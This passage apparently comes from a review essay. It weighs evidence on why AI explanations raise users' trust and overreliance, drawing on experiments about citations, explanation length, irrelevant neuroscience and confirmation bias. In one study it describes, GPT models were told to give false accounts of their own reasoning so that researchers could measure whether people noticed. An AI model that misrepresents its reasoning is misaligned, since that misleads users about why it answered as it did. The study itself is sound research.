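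### A small sample and an extreme case

Correll and colleagues call their model an intentionally extreme case. Its bias was complete and followed a simple rule, whereas a deployed system might be biased only slightly, or through a proxy for race such as postcode. People might miss a subtler bias even without distracting material, so adding charts might make less difference. Alternatively, charts might have a larger effect when the bias is harder to see.

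The participants were online workers judging strangers' exam results, and the decisions affected nobody. An admissions officer who had to defend each decision might examine the profiles more closely. Participants also saw only eight cases, which gave them little chance to find a pattern across race and gender. Somebody who used the model every day would see far more cases.

The baseline group saw the university's name along with the answer, so the experiment can't measure how much the name had already raised trust. No group saw an equally large display of useful information, such as the model's error rates for Black men and for everyone else, so we can't tell whether irrelevant charts persuade people as well as relevant ones do.

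More material does not always raise trust, either. Wall and colleagues cite a study by René Kizilcec in which too much information reduced trust. They also describe an experiment with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, in which people's trust increased as a chart showed more forecasts, then levelled off at between six and nine. Charts with more than nine were hard to use and had some adverse effects on trust. Correll and colleagues tested only three amounts of material, always added in the same order. Their largest display may not have been large enough to lower trust.

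## Authority: the explanation makes the AI look like an expert

People who know a subject can usually say why an answer is right, so listeners learn to treat reasons as a sign of knowledge. On the authority account, they treat an AI's explanation the same way. Three paragraphs about entry rules, airline desks and renewal times make the chatbot sound like a passport expert. The traveller accepts the "no" because it seems to come from an expert, and hardly considers whether the paragraphs support it. This would explain why explanations can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. It would also explain why irrelevant material might have the same effect, since it only has to look like an expert's work.

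An AI can also have authority before it explains anything, because of its maker's name, its reputation or its past answers. But that authority also makes people more willing to accept answers without explanations, so it can't by itself account for a difference in trust between people who see an explanation and people who don't. For authority to account for that difference, the explanation itself must add some. Testing this requires a comparison group that sees only the answers.

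### Health claims with good, bad and no explanations

*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) included such a condition in an early experiment with ChatGPT explanations. The 300 American participants rated ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). They rated each claim again after seeing a verdict from what they believed was an AI fact-checker, which was wrong half the time.

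One group saw only a sentence stating that the claim was likely to be true or false. Another also saw an implausible explanation, which was vague, supported a different conclusion or discussed something unrelated, such as cats when the claim was about humans. The third group saw a plausible explanation by ChatGPT. The table gives averages across the ten claims. "Changed sides" means that someone who believed a claim or had no opinion came to disbelieve it, or the reverse.

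| What users saw | Moved towards the AI's verdict | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| Implausible explanation | 59.6% | 24.9% |
| Plausible explanation | 68.8% | 35.2% |

Most of the movement towards the AI's answers happened without any explanation. People may have deferred to the AI from the start, or they may have moved towards any answer they saw first. Plausible explanations added about 11 percentage points, while implausible ones added almost nothing. Of the people who saw implausible explanations, 42% complained about the quality of the advice.

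If giving any reason at all made an AI look like an expert, the implausible explanations should have worked better than they did. A defender of the authority account could fairly reply that an assistant that brings up cats for no reason doesn't look like an expert. But that means readers take in enough of an explanation to notice when it is absurd, so the defender would have to claim that they check only whether it sounds competent.

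The AI misled many people just by sounding competent. It was wrong about five claims, and most participants were initially right about three of them. After a verdict with no explanation, the majority was still right about all three. After an implausible explanation it was right about two, and after a plausible one it was wrong about all three. In the paper's results, only plausible explanations overturned the majority every time, although its discussion suggests that even simple advice did so.

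Participants who reported more trust in the assistant at the end had moved somewhat further towards its verdicts. The correlation averaged about 0.30 when the assistant gave only a verdict, 0.27 when it added an implausible explanation, and 0.16 when it added a plausible one. Sergeeva and colleagues infer that people rely on a system's reputation when they have little other information, and judge a plausible explanation on its merits. They write that someone can distrust the system but "think it made a good point".

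This counts against the idea that explanations persuade people by increasing their trust in the source, though not decisively. With about 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.14 between the correlations for a single claim, and the paper doesn't test the gap across all ten claims. Plausible explanations might also have raised everyone's trust by a similar amount, which would have made people more willing to accept the verdicts without strengthening the correlation within the group.

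### Citations as a sign of expertise

Citations allow a cleaner test of authority, because experts use them and readers rarely open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got citations to pages that a web search had found for their answer, while others got citations to random pages from other people's questions.

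Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, but that five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations raised trust less than valid ones, though the paper reports that even these made answers more trusted than uncited ones. The evidence for that last claim is thin, because the only direct comparison the paper describes covers answers whose random citations people had checked, and people trusted these no more than uncited answers (7.55 against 7.73, p = .38). The analysis of the number of citations also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them, so its result is less certain than it appears.

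Participants checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, and they trusted those answers less. The researchers' interpretation is that participants checked because they already distrusted the answers. A participant in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI fact-checking, described doing this: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Checking may instead have lowered trust, if citations impress people only until they look at them. The result fits both explanations because participants chose which answers to check.

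Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested reference links on a much larger scale. They showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI search answers to nine questions, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, and one group also saw links. The links raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

For seven of the questions, the researchers sometimes replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. The swap made no significant difference to trust, even though people who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page than people who saw none. Li and Aral conclude that a "veneer of rigor" creates trust whether or not the references are sound. Their data support this only in part, because an answer with one bad link could still have good ones. Sources can also help people reject wrong answers,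 as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so they can provide evidence to people who use them as well as making an answer look authoritative to people who don't.

Another group in the same experiment read a general account of how Google's AI search works before seeing the answers. The account mentioned advanced models, high-quality web results and human quality raters, which might make a system look expert, but it also listed the system's limitations. Reading the account had no effect on trust on average (−0.011). It did raise trust among people who had never used generative AI, who may have had weaker opinions about the technology beforehand.

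### Trust in the AI's competence

Unlike these experiments, *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure whether an explanation made the AI seem more competent and whether that led people to follow it. Its 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw a SHAP display of the features behind the AI's answer. The researchers had altered the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and participants never learned how well they were doing. On average, participants switched from a correct judgement to a wrong AI answer on about one of the twelve cars.

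Afterwards, participants rated how transparent the AI was and how competent it was at estimating prices. The researchers call this second rating "competence-based trust". A statistical model of the results linked the explanation to overreliance in three steps:

- People who saw the explanation found the AI more transparent (0.192).
- People who found it more transparent also found it more competent (0.796).
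- People who found it more competent more often gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI answer (0.265).

This is the sequence that the authority account describes, and all three links were statistically significant. However, the effect through the whole chain is the product of the three links, which is only about 0.04 standard deviations. The simple correlations are also weak. Seeing an explanation correlated at 0.097 with competence-based trust and at 0.105 with wrong switches, and with 200 people neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

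The researchers randomised only the explanation, so the other two steps are correlations between what participants did or reported. Because the trust questions came after the task, people who had followed the AI several times might have justified doing so by rating it as competent. The model also contained a second route of similar size, in which people who found the AI transparent held it more responsible for the outcome. They may then have taken less care over their own decisions, which is closer to low motivation than to deference.

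Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that users kept most of their trust in wrong answers when the explanations resembled expert communication. This finding fits the authority account better than the car-price results do, since a SHAP chart looks little like an expert speaking. But expert-sounding text also tends to contain apparent evidence, and users may have been weighing that evidence.

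### Changing the source and keeping the text

Researchers could separate the effect of the source from that of the content by showing everybody the same answers, half of them wrong, and varying who appears to have written them. Each participant would read that the answers came from an expert system, a novice system or an anonymous person. Under each label, one group would see only the answers, another would also see a plain argument for each answer, and other groups would see the same argument with citations, a technical tone or both. The citations would have to add no real evidence, and the arguments would have to be equally long, because length may impress readers for other reasons.

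If the authority account is right, an explanation should have less effect when a label discredits the source. Suppose that when the source is labeled an expert, people accept 60% of bare answers and 75% of answers with an argument, and that when it is labeled a novice, they accept 50% of bare answers. If the argument persuades people by its content, it should be about as persuasive from a novice, so acceptance should rise from 50% to about 66%, the same shift in standard normal scores as from 60% to 75%. If the argument works mainly by making the source look expert, acceptance should rise much less, perhaps to 53%.

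The experiment needs the anonymous label because saying nothing about a source differs from discrediting it. If explanations can make an unknown source seem authoritative, citations and a technical tone should have a clear effect under this label and little effect under the novice label. The experiment would need many participants, because detecting a difference between two explanation effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size.

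*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) comes closest to this design. Its 285 participants rated advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. The facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning were the same in each style, and the advice had a label naming the correct source, a label naming the wrong one, or no label. People rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, and on eight of ten when there was no label, so writing like an expert can raise ratings even when the advice isn't attributed to one. Wrong labels also raised ratings of the AI-style advice for overall quality by 0.42 standard deviations. But the experiment didn't compare advice with and without an explanation, and it measured how people rated the advice rather than whether they relied on it.

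A label may also be too weak to discredit a source. Li and Aral presented the same AI-written text to one group as an ordinary search result and told them that AI had not created it. Trust rose by only 0.043 points, a difference that was not statistically significant in a further check (p = .27). Researchers would therefore need to confirm that participants noticed and believed the novice label.

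### Whether deference is a mistake

Deferring to a source with a good record is often reasonable. Most travellers can't work out a country's entry rules for themselves, and a chatbot that has been right about many countries is probably right about the next one. Users also seem to track such records to some extent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated a language model's reliability at 5.4 out of 7 when its advice was helpful and 4.0 when it was mixed. Sergeeva and colleagues review earlier research on advice, which found that advisers gain a good reputation slowly and lose it quickly, but that even persistently bad advice shifted people's numerical estimates by about 10%.

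However, a good record is a reason to accept the bare answer. It doesn't justify accepting more answers because explanations come with them. For that, convincing explanations have to accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds that the answer is right, given a convincing explanation = odds beforehand × P(convincing explanation | right) ÷ P(convincing explanation | wrong)

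If a chatbot is right nine times in ten, the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. If it explains its wrong answers just as convincingly as its right ones, a convincing explanation doesn't change those odds. A convincing explanation from a person is often better evidence, because somebody who doesn't know a subject will usually struggle to give fluent and well-referenced reasons. Language models have less trouble with this. For the health experiment, ChatGPT wrote arguments both for and against every claim, and only one of the participants who read the plausible explanations remarked that an explanation seemed slightly off.

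## Complexity: more material impresses readers or hides the flaw

On the complexity account, an explanation raises trust by being long, detailed or technical, whether or not the chatbot seems like an expert. In one version, the traveller takes the length and detail of the chatbot's three paragraphs as signs of a good answer. In the other, the extra material draws attention away from the one fact that would have made the traveller object. Suppose the second paragraph mentions in passing that the country requires a passport to be valid only until the visitor leaves. The traveller would probably notice that this contradicts the chatbot's "no" if the explanation were two lines long, but could more easily miss it among details about airline desks and renewal times.

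Both versions predict more trust and more overreliance, but they differ on correct answers. If length impresses people, they should accept more answers, both correct and wrong. If length hides flaws, they should accept only more wrong answers, because correct ones have no flaw to hide, and they should get worse at telling the two apart. The invented figures below show the difference.

| Explanation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
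|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Long, if length impresses | 89% | 56% | 1.08 | −0.69 |
| Long, if length hides flaws | 80% | 56% | 0.69 | −0.50 |

An experiment that measured only overreliance would find a rate of 56% whether the extra material impressed readers or hid the flaw. Extra material can hide the flaw only from readers who would have spotted it in a shorter text, not from those who know too little to recognise it.

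### Longer explanations from language models

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of explanation length on 179 people. Each person saw 40 language model answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. Some answers came with only a statement of how sure the model was (about nine words). Others came with a short explanation (typically 24 to 34 words) or a long one (64 to 115 words). The researchers also varied whether the text expressed low, medium or high confidence.

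People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers without reasons, and most confident when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not.

The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, where guessing would give 0.5. The Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that there is no real difference.

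Steyvers and colleagues call this a length bias and suggest that people read the explanations superficially, using length as a cue to accuracy. The result fits the idea that length impresses people, but it is weaker evidence about whether length hides flaws, because most participants lacked the knowledge to find any. When they overruled the model on the exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's own answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

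The long explanations probably contained more reasons as well as more words, because the researchers asked the model to use as few words as possible for the short ones and set no limit for the long ones. People may have given weight to the extra reasons without being able to tell that they were no help. People also responded to wording as well as length, since an opening such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence considerably.

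### Irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have separated length from content more carefully, using explanations of human behaviour instead of AI answers. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues started this line of research with *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), in which they added irrelevant brain science to good and bad explanations. One of their examples was the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

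Adding brain science made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when brain science was added. But the versions with brain science were also longer, so novices might have been responding to length.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, therefore varied length and neuroscience separately. They lengthened some explanations with psychological wording that added nothing, and shortened some of those with neuroscience. More than 300 people rated the explanations from −3 (very unsatisfying) to 3 (very satisfying). Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, while those with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. The two effects were independent, and both were much smaller than the gap between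 good explanations (0.58) and bad ones (−0.13). This study is better evidence than the language model experiment that length itself impresses people, because the researchers knew the extra words added nothing.

In a further experiment, technical language didn't make explanations more satisfying. Those that mentioned "brain scans" and those that mentioned "fMRI scans" and named specific brain areas both had an average rating of 0.29. Explanations without neuroscience averaged −0.03, although those ratings came from participants in the earlier experiment. If any mention of the brain is enough, the appeal may come from the prestige of brain science, which is closer to authority than to complexity. Pictures don't seem to be the cause either. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for the claim that brain images are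 unusually persuasive.

Another experiment in the 2015 paper bears on whether irrelevant material hides flaws. Participants saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or called them equal. They chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience, 51.7% when only the bad one did, and 72% when both did. Weisberg and colleagues concluded that neuroscience disguises bad explanations. But if it had kept people from noticing circular reasoning, they should also have done worse when both explanations contained it. It seems more likely that neuroscience made the bad explanation more attractive without hiding what was wrong with it. The comparison isn't decisive, because people who see the same brain science in both texts can easily ignore it.

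If irrelevant material hides flaws, it should raise ratings of bad explanations more than ratings of good ones. The 2008 study found this pattern. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) did not find it in an online experiment with 430 people, although adding neuroscience still raised ratings among people with less expertise.

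One possible reason is that Väth and colleagues put the neuroscience in a separate sentence. In the 2015 experiments, neuroscience had little effect on the one topic where it was also in a separate sentence, and some readers said it seemed unconnected to the rest. Irrelevant material may hide a flaw only when it is mixed in with the reasoning. The studies differ in other ways, though, so this is a guess.

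Irrelevant neuroscience also has a mild effect overall, according to a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that Väth and colleagues cite. The effect may depend on what readers already believe. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) found that people judged the same neuroscience persuasive only when it supported their beliefs. Complexity alone can't explain that difference, because the material was equally complex for everyone.

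### The illusion of explanatory depth

Detail may also raise trust by making readers feel that they understand. People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, which Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and rated their understanding lower after writing step-by-step explanations of four of them. They overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

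*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Readers of AI explanations could make a similar mistake. The traveller can follow the point about airlines turning people away, and may therefore think they understand why the chatbot said "no".

The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes that the illusion of understanding could grow when people can easily ask an AI, or when they mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. Some results in AI experiments fit this idea. In the hiring experiment, people who saw charts said they understood the algorithm better but stayed closer to its bad scores. In the bar-exam experiment, people who saw the fullest display were more satisfied with the explanation, yet nobody could describe the model's rule.

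Neither experiment tested whether the feeling of understanding caused people to rely on the AI. Researchers could test this by asking half the participants to write down how the reasons lead to the answer before deciding whether to accept it. If writing reduced overreliance more after long explanations than after short ones, that would suggest the extra detail had given readers a false sense of understanding. A similar reduction after both would be weak evidence, because writing might make anyone more careful.

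### Whether the form of an explanation matters

If people take complexity as a sign of quality, a chart full of bars might impress them more than a plain sentence with the same content. *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) compared formats for explaining Bayesian optimisation, a method of finding good settings for a machine by trial when nobody knows the formula that links the settings to the result. The 213 participants adjusted a simulated egg cooker to produce soft-boiled eggs. An AI recommended settings, some of them wrong, and the explanation showed which settings to change and within what range. A third of the participants saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as a list of rules and a third as sentences.

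Average trust scores rose from 58.6 without explanations to 61.2 with them, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Trust rose by 3.5 points with rules, 2.6 with charts and 1.6 with sentences. Scores did not differ significantly between the formats (p = .26), but with 71 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that having an explanation matters more than its format. But everyone cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with them, so practice may account for some of the rise in trust. The explanations were also accurate and useful. People cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without them and 54% with them, which is a good reason to trust the system more. The experiment therefore suggests that charts are no more impressive than sentences, but it didn't test whether people would trust a useless explanation just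 because it was there.

An earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did include useless explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI's help. Some of the AI's suggestions had no explanation, some had an ordinary one, and others had a false account of the model's reasoning, which the researchers had told it to give. When people rated the suggestions one at a time, they trusted all types about equally (p = .60), rating them close to 4 out of 5 on average.

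People therefore trusted suggestions with false explanations as much as those with ordinary ones. But they trusted suggestions with no explanation just as much, so this result doesn't show that adding an explanation raises trust. Ratings were also already so high that they had little room to increase.

Differences did appear when participants ranked several suggestions by trustworthiness. They ranked suggestions with false explanations below those with ordinary ones, and both above a suggestion that only claimed the AI had thought carefully. The comparison with that claim may exaggerate the benefit of explanations, because some participants said the claim made them trust the AI less. Sharma and colleagues point out that people usually see one AI response at a time, when they seem much worse at noticing a false explanation. The experiment also couldn't measure overreliance, because headlines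 have no single correct answer.

### When more material lowers trust

Complexity could also lower trust, because readers may find a long or confusing explanation frustrating or suspect that it conceals something. Some participants in Sharma and colleagues' experiment said that irrelevant information and metaphors lowered their trust, and that concise responses raised it.

Väth and colleagues found a similar reaction among 887 biology and biochemistry students, who each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge in class. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with irrelevant neuroscience. The bad explanation averaged about zero both on its own (−0.04) and with the neuroscience (0.07). These results suggest that irrelevant material can lower ratings of a good explanation without raising those of a bad one, but they come from a single topic and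 the paper gives no significance test for them.

But more material doesn't always make a task harder. The people adjusting the egg cooker reported less mental effort when they had explanations, although practice may also have helped here. Frustration may depend on whether readers can use the explanation. Frustration may also affect trust and reliance differently, because someone tired of a long explanation might rate the AI poorly but still accept its answer to finish the task.

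### Varying the amount, the relevance and the visibility of the flaw

Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying the amount of material, its relevance and how easy the flaw is to see. Participants might judge a chatbot's answers about entry rules, half of them wrong. Each answer would come with one sentence from the country's regulations that settles the question. Some participants would see this sentence in a box next to the answer, and others would see it in the middle of the explanation. The explanation would be 50, 200 or 800 words long, and the added material would either be relevant to the answer or be about travel in general. Another group would see only the answer and the boxed sentence.

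If length impresses people, longer explanations should increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, even when the added material is irrelevant and the deciding sentence is in the box. If length hides flaws, longer explanations should increase acceptance of wrong answers when the deciding sentence is buried, but have little effect when it is in the box. If complexity frustrates readers, trust should fall at 800 words, and perhaps sooner when the material is irrelevant. Trust might rise before it falls, so an experiment with only two lengths could miss the drop.

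The researchers would also need to know who noticed the contradiction, so after each decision they could ask participants whether anything on the page counted against the answer. Suppose 60% of participants notice the contradiction in a short explanation and 28% in a long one. Suppose also that they accept 20% of wrong answers when they notice it and 70% when they don't. Acceptance of wrong answers would then rise from 40% with the short explanation to 56% with the long one because fewer people noticed the contradiction. If it rose to 65% instead, the other nine points would need a different cause, such as participants being impressed by the explanation's length.

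This calculation assumes that people reject the answer because they notice the contradiction. But they may notice it because they already distrust the answer and look for errors, just as distrust may have led some people to check citations. The box helps because the researchers, not the participants, decide who gets an easy view of the deciding sentence. If nearly everyone notices the contradiction in the box and longer explanations still make people accept more wrong answers, hidden flaws can't be the main reason.

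## Confirmation bias: the explanation supports what the user already believes

Confirmation bias is the tendency to process information selectively, in a way that preserves or strengthens existing beliefs. A traveller who already believes that every country requires six months of passport validity will not be surprised by the chatbot's "no", and may only skim the three paragraphs of explanation. Someone who once entered the same country on a nearly expired passport may search them for a mistake. If confirmation bias is why explanations raise trust, they should do so mainly for people who already leaned towards the AI's answer.

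Confirmation bias could act at three points. People may accept an answer because they favoured it before they asked. They may read the explanation less critically when it supports their beliefs. Afterwards, they may remember only the reasons that fit those beliefs.

People favour answers they agree with even without an explanation. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, cites an experiment in which advice raised people's certainty more when it matched their first judgement. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews similar findings and an exception, a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed with them. A preference for expected answers is therefore not enough to account for why explanations may increase trust.

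### When it is reasonable to favour an expected answer

Someone who reasons perfectly will also be more convinced by an answer that fits what they know. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that a country will refuse her passport, while Ben, who has the same kind of passport, thinks the chance is 30%. They ask a chatbot whether the country will accept it, and the chatbot says no. Both know that it gets nine in ten such questions right, whether the correct answer is yes or no, so by Bayes' rule its answer multiplies the odds of a refusal by nine. They judge its explanation to be twice as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one, which doubles the odds again. Ana is now about 99% sure of a refusal, and Ben about 89%.

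| Belief that the country would refuse the passport | Before asking | After the bare "no" | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| Ben | 30% | 79.4% | 88.5% |

Ana ends up more convinced than Ben, but neither is biased, because Ana gave the answer and the explanation the same weight as Ben did. The explanation shifted Ben's confidence by more percentage points than Ana's. If it had tripled Ana's odds and left Ben's unchanged, that would be a sign of confirmation bias.

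Ana may also reasonably come to trust the chatbot more than Ben does. Suppose neither knows how accurate it is, and both think it equally likely to be right 95% of the time or half the time. After the chatbot answers "no", Ana should put the chance that it is right 95% of the time at 61%, and Ben should put it at 39%. Higher trust ratings from people who agreed with an AI are therefore not evidence of bias.

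### What people learn from explanations

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on selective learning, from two experiments. In one, 607 lay people played an investment game with real stakes. They could keep 10 units of money or invest them with a stranger, who would either repay them double or keep everything. The strangers had made their choices in an earlier study, and participants saw ten of each stranger's traits, such as patience, competitiveness and agreeableness.

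Participants made ten investment decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then the original ten again without help. In the middle stage, one group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw LIME bars showing how much each of the borrower's traits had counted toward the prediction. Participants didn't learn how their investments had turned out until the end.

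At the start, people gave most weight to agreeableness, which the bars showed to be almost irrelevant. They gave it 45% less weight while they could see the bars, but afterwards they went back to weighing it as they had before. They already thought that patient people were more likely to repay and competitive people less likely, and the bars supported both beliefs. In the last stage, people who had seen the bars gave 59% more weight to patience and 149% more to competitiveness. Predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect on how people weighed the traits.

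This looks like confirmation bias, but the bars for patience and competitiveness were also the longest. People may find it easier to learn that something matters than that it doesn't. Bauer and colleagues called confirmation bias one plausible interpretation and designed their other experiment to test it.

The investment game also shows that an explanation can confirm a belief and still make people reject the AI's answer. The AI sometimes predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, because other traits outweighed the competitiveness. People who saw only the prediction refused to invest in 21% of these cases. People who also saw a long bar counting against the borrower refused in 46.5%, and they made less money as a result. Overall, they made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for people who saw only predictions. Confirmation bias would therefore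 not always raise acceptance, because a user may focus on the one part of an explanation that matches what they already believe.

### Estate professionals and their beliefs about prices

In the other experiment, 153 German real estate professionals estimated asking prices per square metre for flats that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. In the main task, they priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros for the three features. Before and after this task, they used sliders to state how many euros each feature added or subtracted.

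Professionals who saw the SHAP values changed their beliefs by an average of €299 per feature. Those who saw only predictions changed them by €165, almost the same as those who had no help (€166). Bauer and colleagues also found that for every €100 difference in the SHAP values professionals had seen, their later beliefs differed by about €47 if the values pointed in the same direction as their original belief and €30 if they pointed in the opposite direction.

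People learned from explanations that contradicted their beliefs, but less than from ones that supported them. The gap was wider for beliefs that the professionals had held with high confidence, at about €45 for supporting explanations and €15 for contradicting ones. For beliefs held with less confidence, the figures were €45 and €34, and the difference was not significant. The apparent effect of confidence is uncertain, since a rough comparison of the two estimates gives a p-value of about .11. The analysis also used 708 stated beliefs from only about 59 people.

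Bauer and colleagues argue that a rational reader would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with their beliefs. That holds for a reader who knows how reliable the explanations are. A reader who suspects that some SHAP values are badly wrong should most doubt the values furthest from what they already believe, especially where they have good reason to be confident. Values that point the opposite way will usually be further from those beliefs, so the result fits reasonable caution as well as bias.

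Researchers could separate confirmation bias from the effect of distance by showing users explanations that are equally far from what they already believe. If a professional thinks a balcony adds €300, SHAP values of +€800 and −€200 are both €500 away from that belief, but only the first supports the idea that balconies raise prices. If the professional's belief moved further towards +€800 than towards −€200, distance could not explain the difference.

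Neither experiment shows that confirming explanations make people accept more AI answers. The sliders measured the professionals' beliefs about features, not how much they relied on the predictions. Bauer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may follow unreliable predictions more often when the explanations fit their beliefs, because people enjoy being told they are right.

### Reading less closely when the AI agrees

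People have reported that they care less about an explanation when they expected the answer. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 lay people about imagined AI systems that priced houses, predicted diabetes, identified birds or drove cars. Some participants would not look at the explanation when a prediction matched their expectations, and one did not want to "waste my time" on it. Most wanted an explanation when the prediction surprised them. But some who were confident in their own judgement would lose trust in the AI and ignore its reasons, so disagreement does not always lead to closer reading. One participant wanted reasons for a house price they already agreed with, to defend it to buyers.

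Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, proposed that people also judge the quality of an explanation by whether it matches what they expected, which they called "explanation confirmation bias". Their 136 participants judged whether answers to questions about a short text were right, and many saw the text with some words highlighted as an explanation. Participants rated highlights chosen by people above those from one of the automatic methods, but only when the answer was right. Pafla and colleagues infer that participants had their own idea of which words mattered and preferred highlights that matched it. The researchers had noticed the same habit in themselves when choosing materials for the study.

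The researchers proposed this idea after seeing the results, and they had not asked participants which words they would have highlighted. Participants may have preferred the human highlights because those actually pointed to the evidence for the answer. Participants who trusted the AI more also made worse judgements (correlation of −0.38). But half of the AI's answers were wrong, so anyone inclined to doubt it had an advantage regardless of what they thought of the highlights.

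In a later experiment, reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, and they spent 46% less time on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first answer.

In part of the study, the researchers also hid an instruction telling participants to pick the wrong option inside an explanation. Of those who passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case, which was also the easiest in the set.

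This is suggestive but incomplete evidence that people stop reading once the AI agrees with them. Spillner and colleagues did not hide the same instruction in an explanation that disagreed with participants, so they can't say how many would have missed it there. They also concluded that they had hidden it too well. Agreement shortened decisions by a similar proportion when there was no explanation to read, so much of the time saved may have come from participants having nothing left to decide.

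If people do skip explanations that agree with them, that is a problem for the confirmation bias account, because an explanation can't persuade people by its content if they don't read it. Its presence could still reassure them, or they might read just enough to see that it agrees with them. In either case, a bad explanation should reassure them about as well as a good one.

### Police officers who had already made up their minds

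An experiment on predictive policing came close to testing whether people accept explained answers because they already favour them. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people where to send a patrol. Participants read investigation notes, chose one of several places on a map, saw the AI's choice and then made their final decision. The AI was wrong in four of the eight rounds. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw an explanation in text, graphics or both.

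The form of explanation made no significant difference to any measure of appropriate trust among the lay people, and no major difference among the officers. These measures included how often participants followed correct recommendations, rejected wrong ones, and switched to the AI's choice. Officers who saw both text and graphics reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others. With only 12 officers spread over four conditions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

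Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the officers used the AI to confirm their professional judgement. Half of the officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning first and then looked at the recommendation, and some said they appreciated the AI when it agreed with them. But the procedure required everyone to choose before seeing the AI's answer, so we can infer little about the officers' habits from the order they described. The paper also cites Selten and colleagues, who found that police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. This is better evidence that people prefer answers they agree with, but it doesn't show that explanations strengthen that preference.

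The researchers recorded each participant's first choice, so they could have compared how explanations affected people who initially agreed with the AI and people who didn't, but the paper does not report this comparison. It would have been a rather weak test of confirmation bias for the lay people, because they based their first choices on notes they had just read, not on long-held beliefs.

### Comparing people who agreed with people who did not

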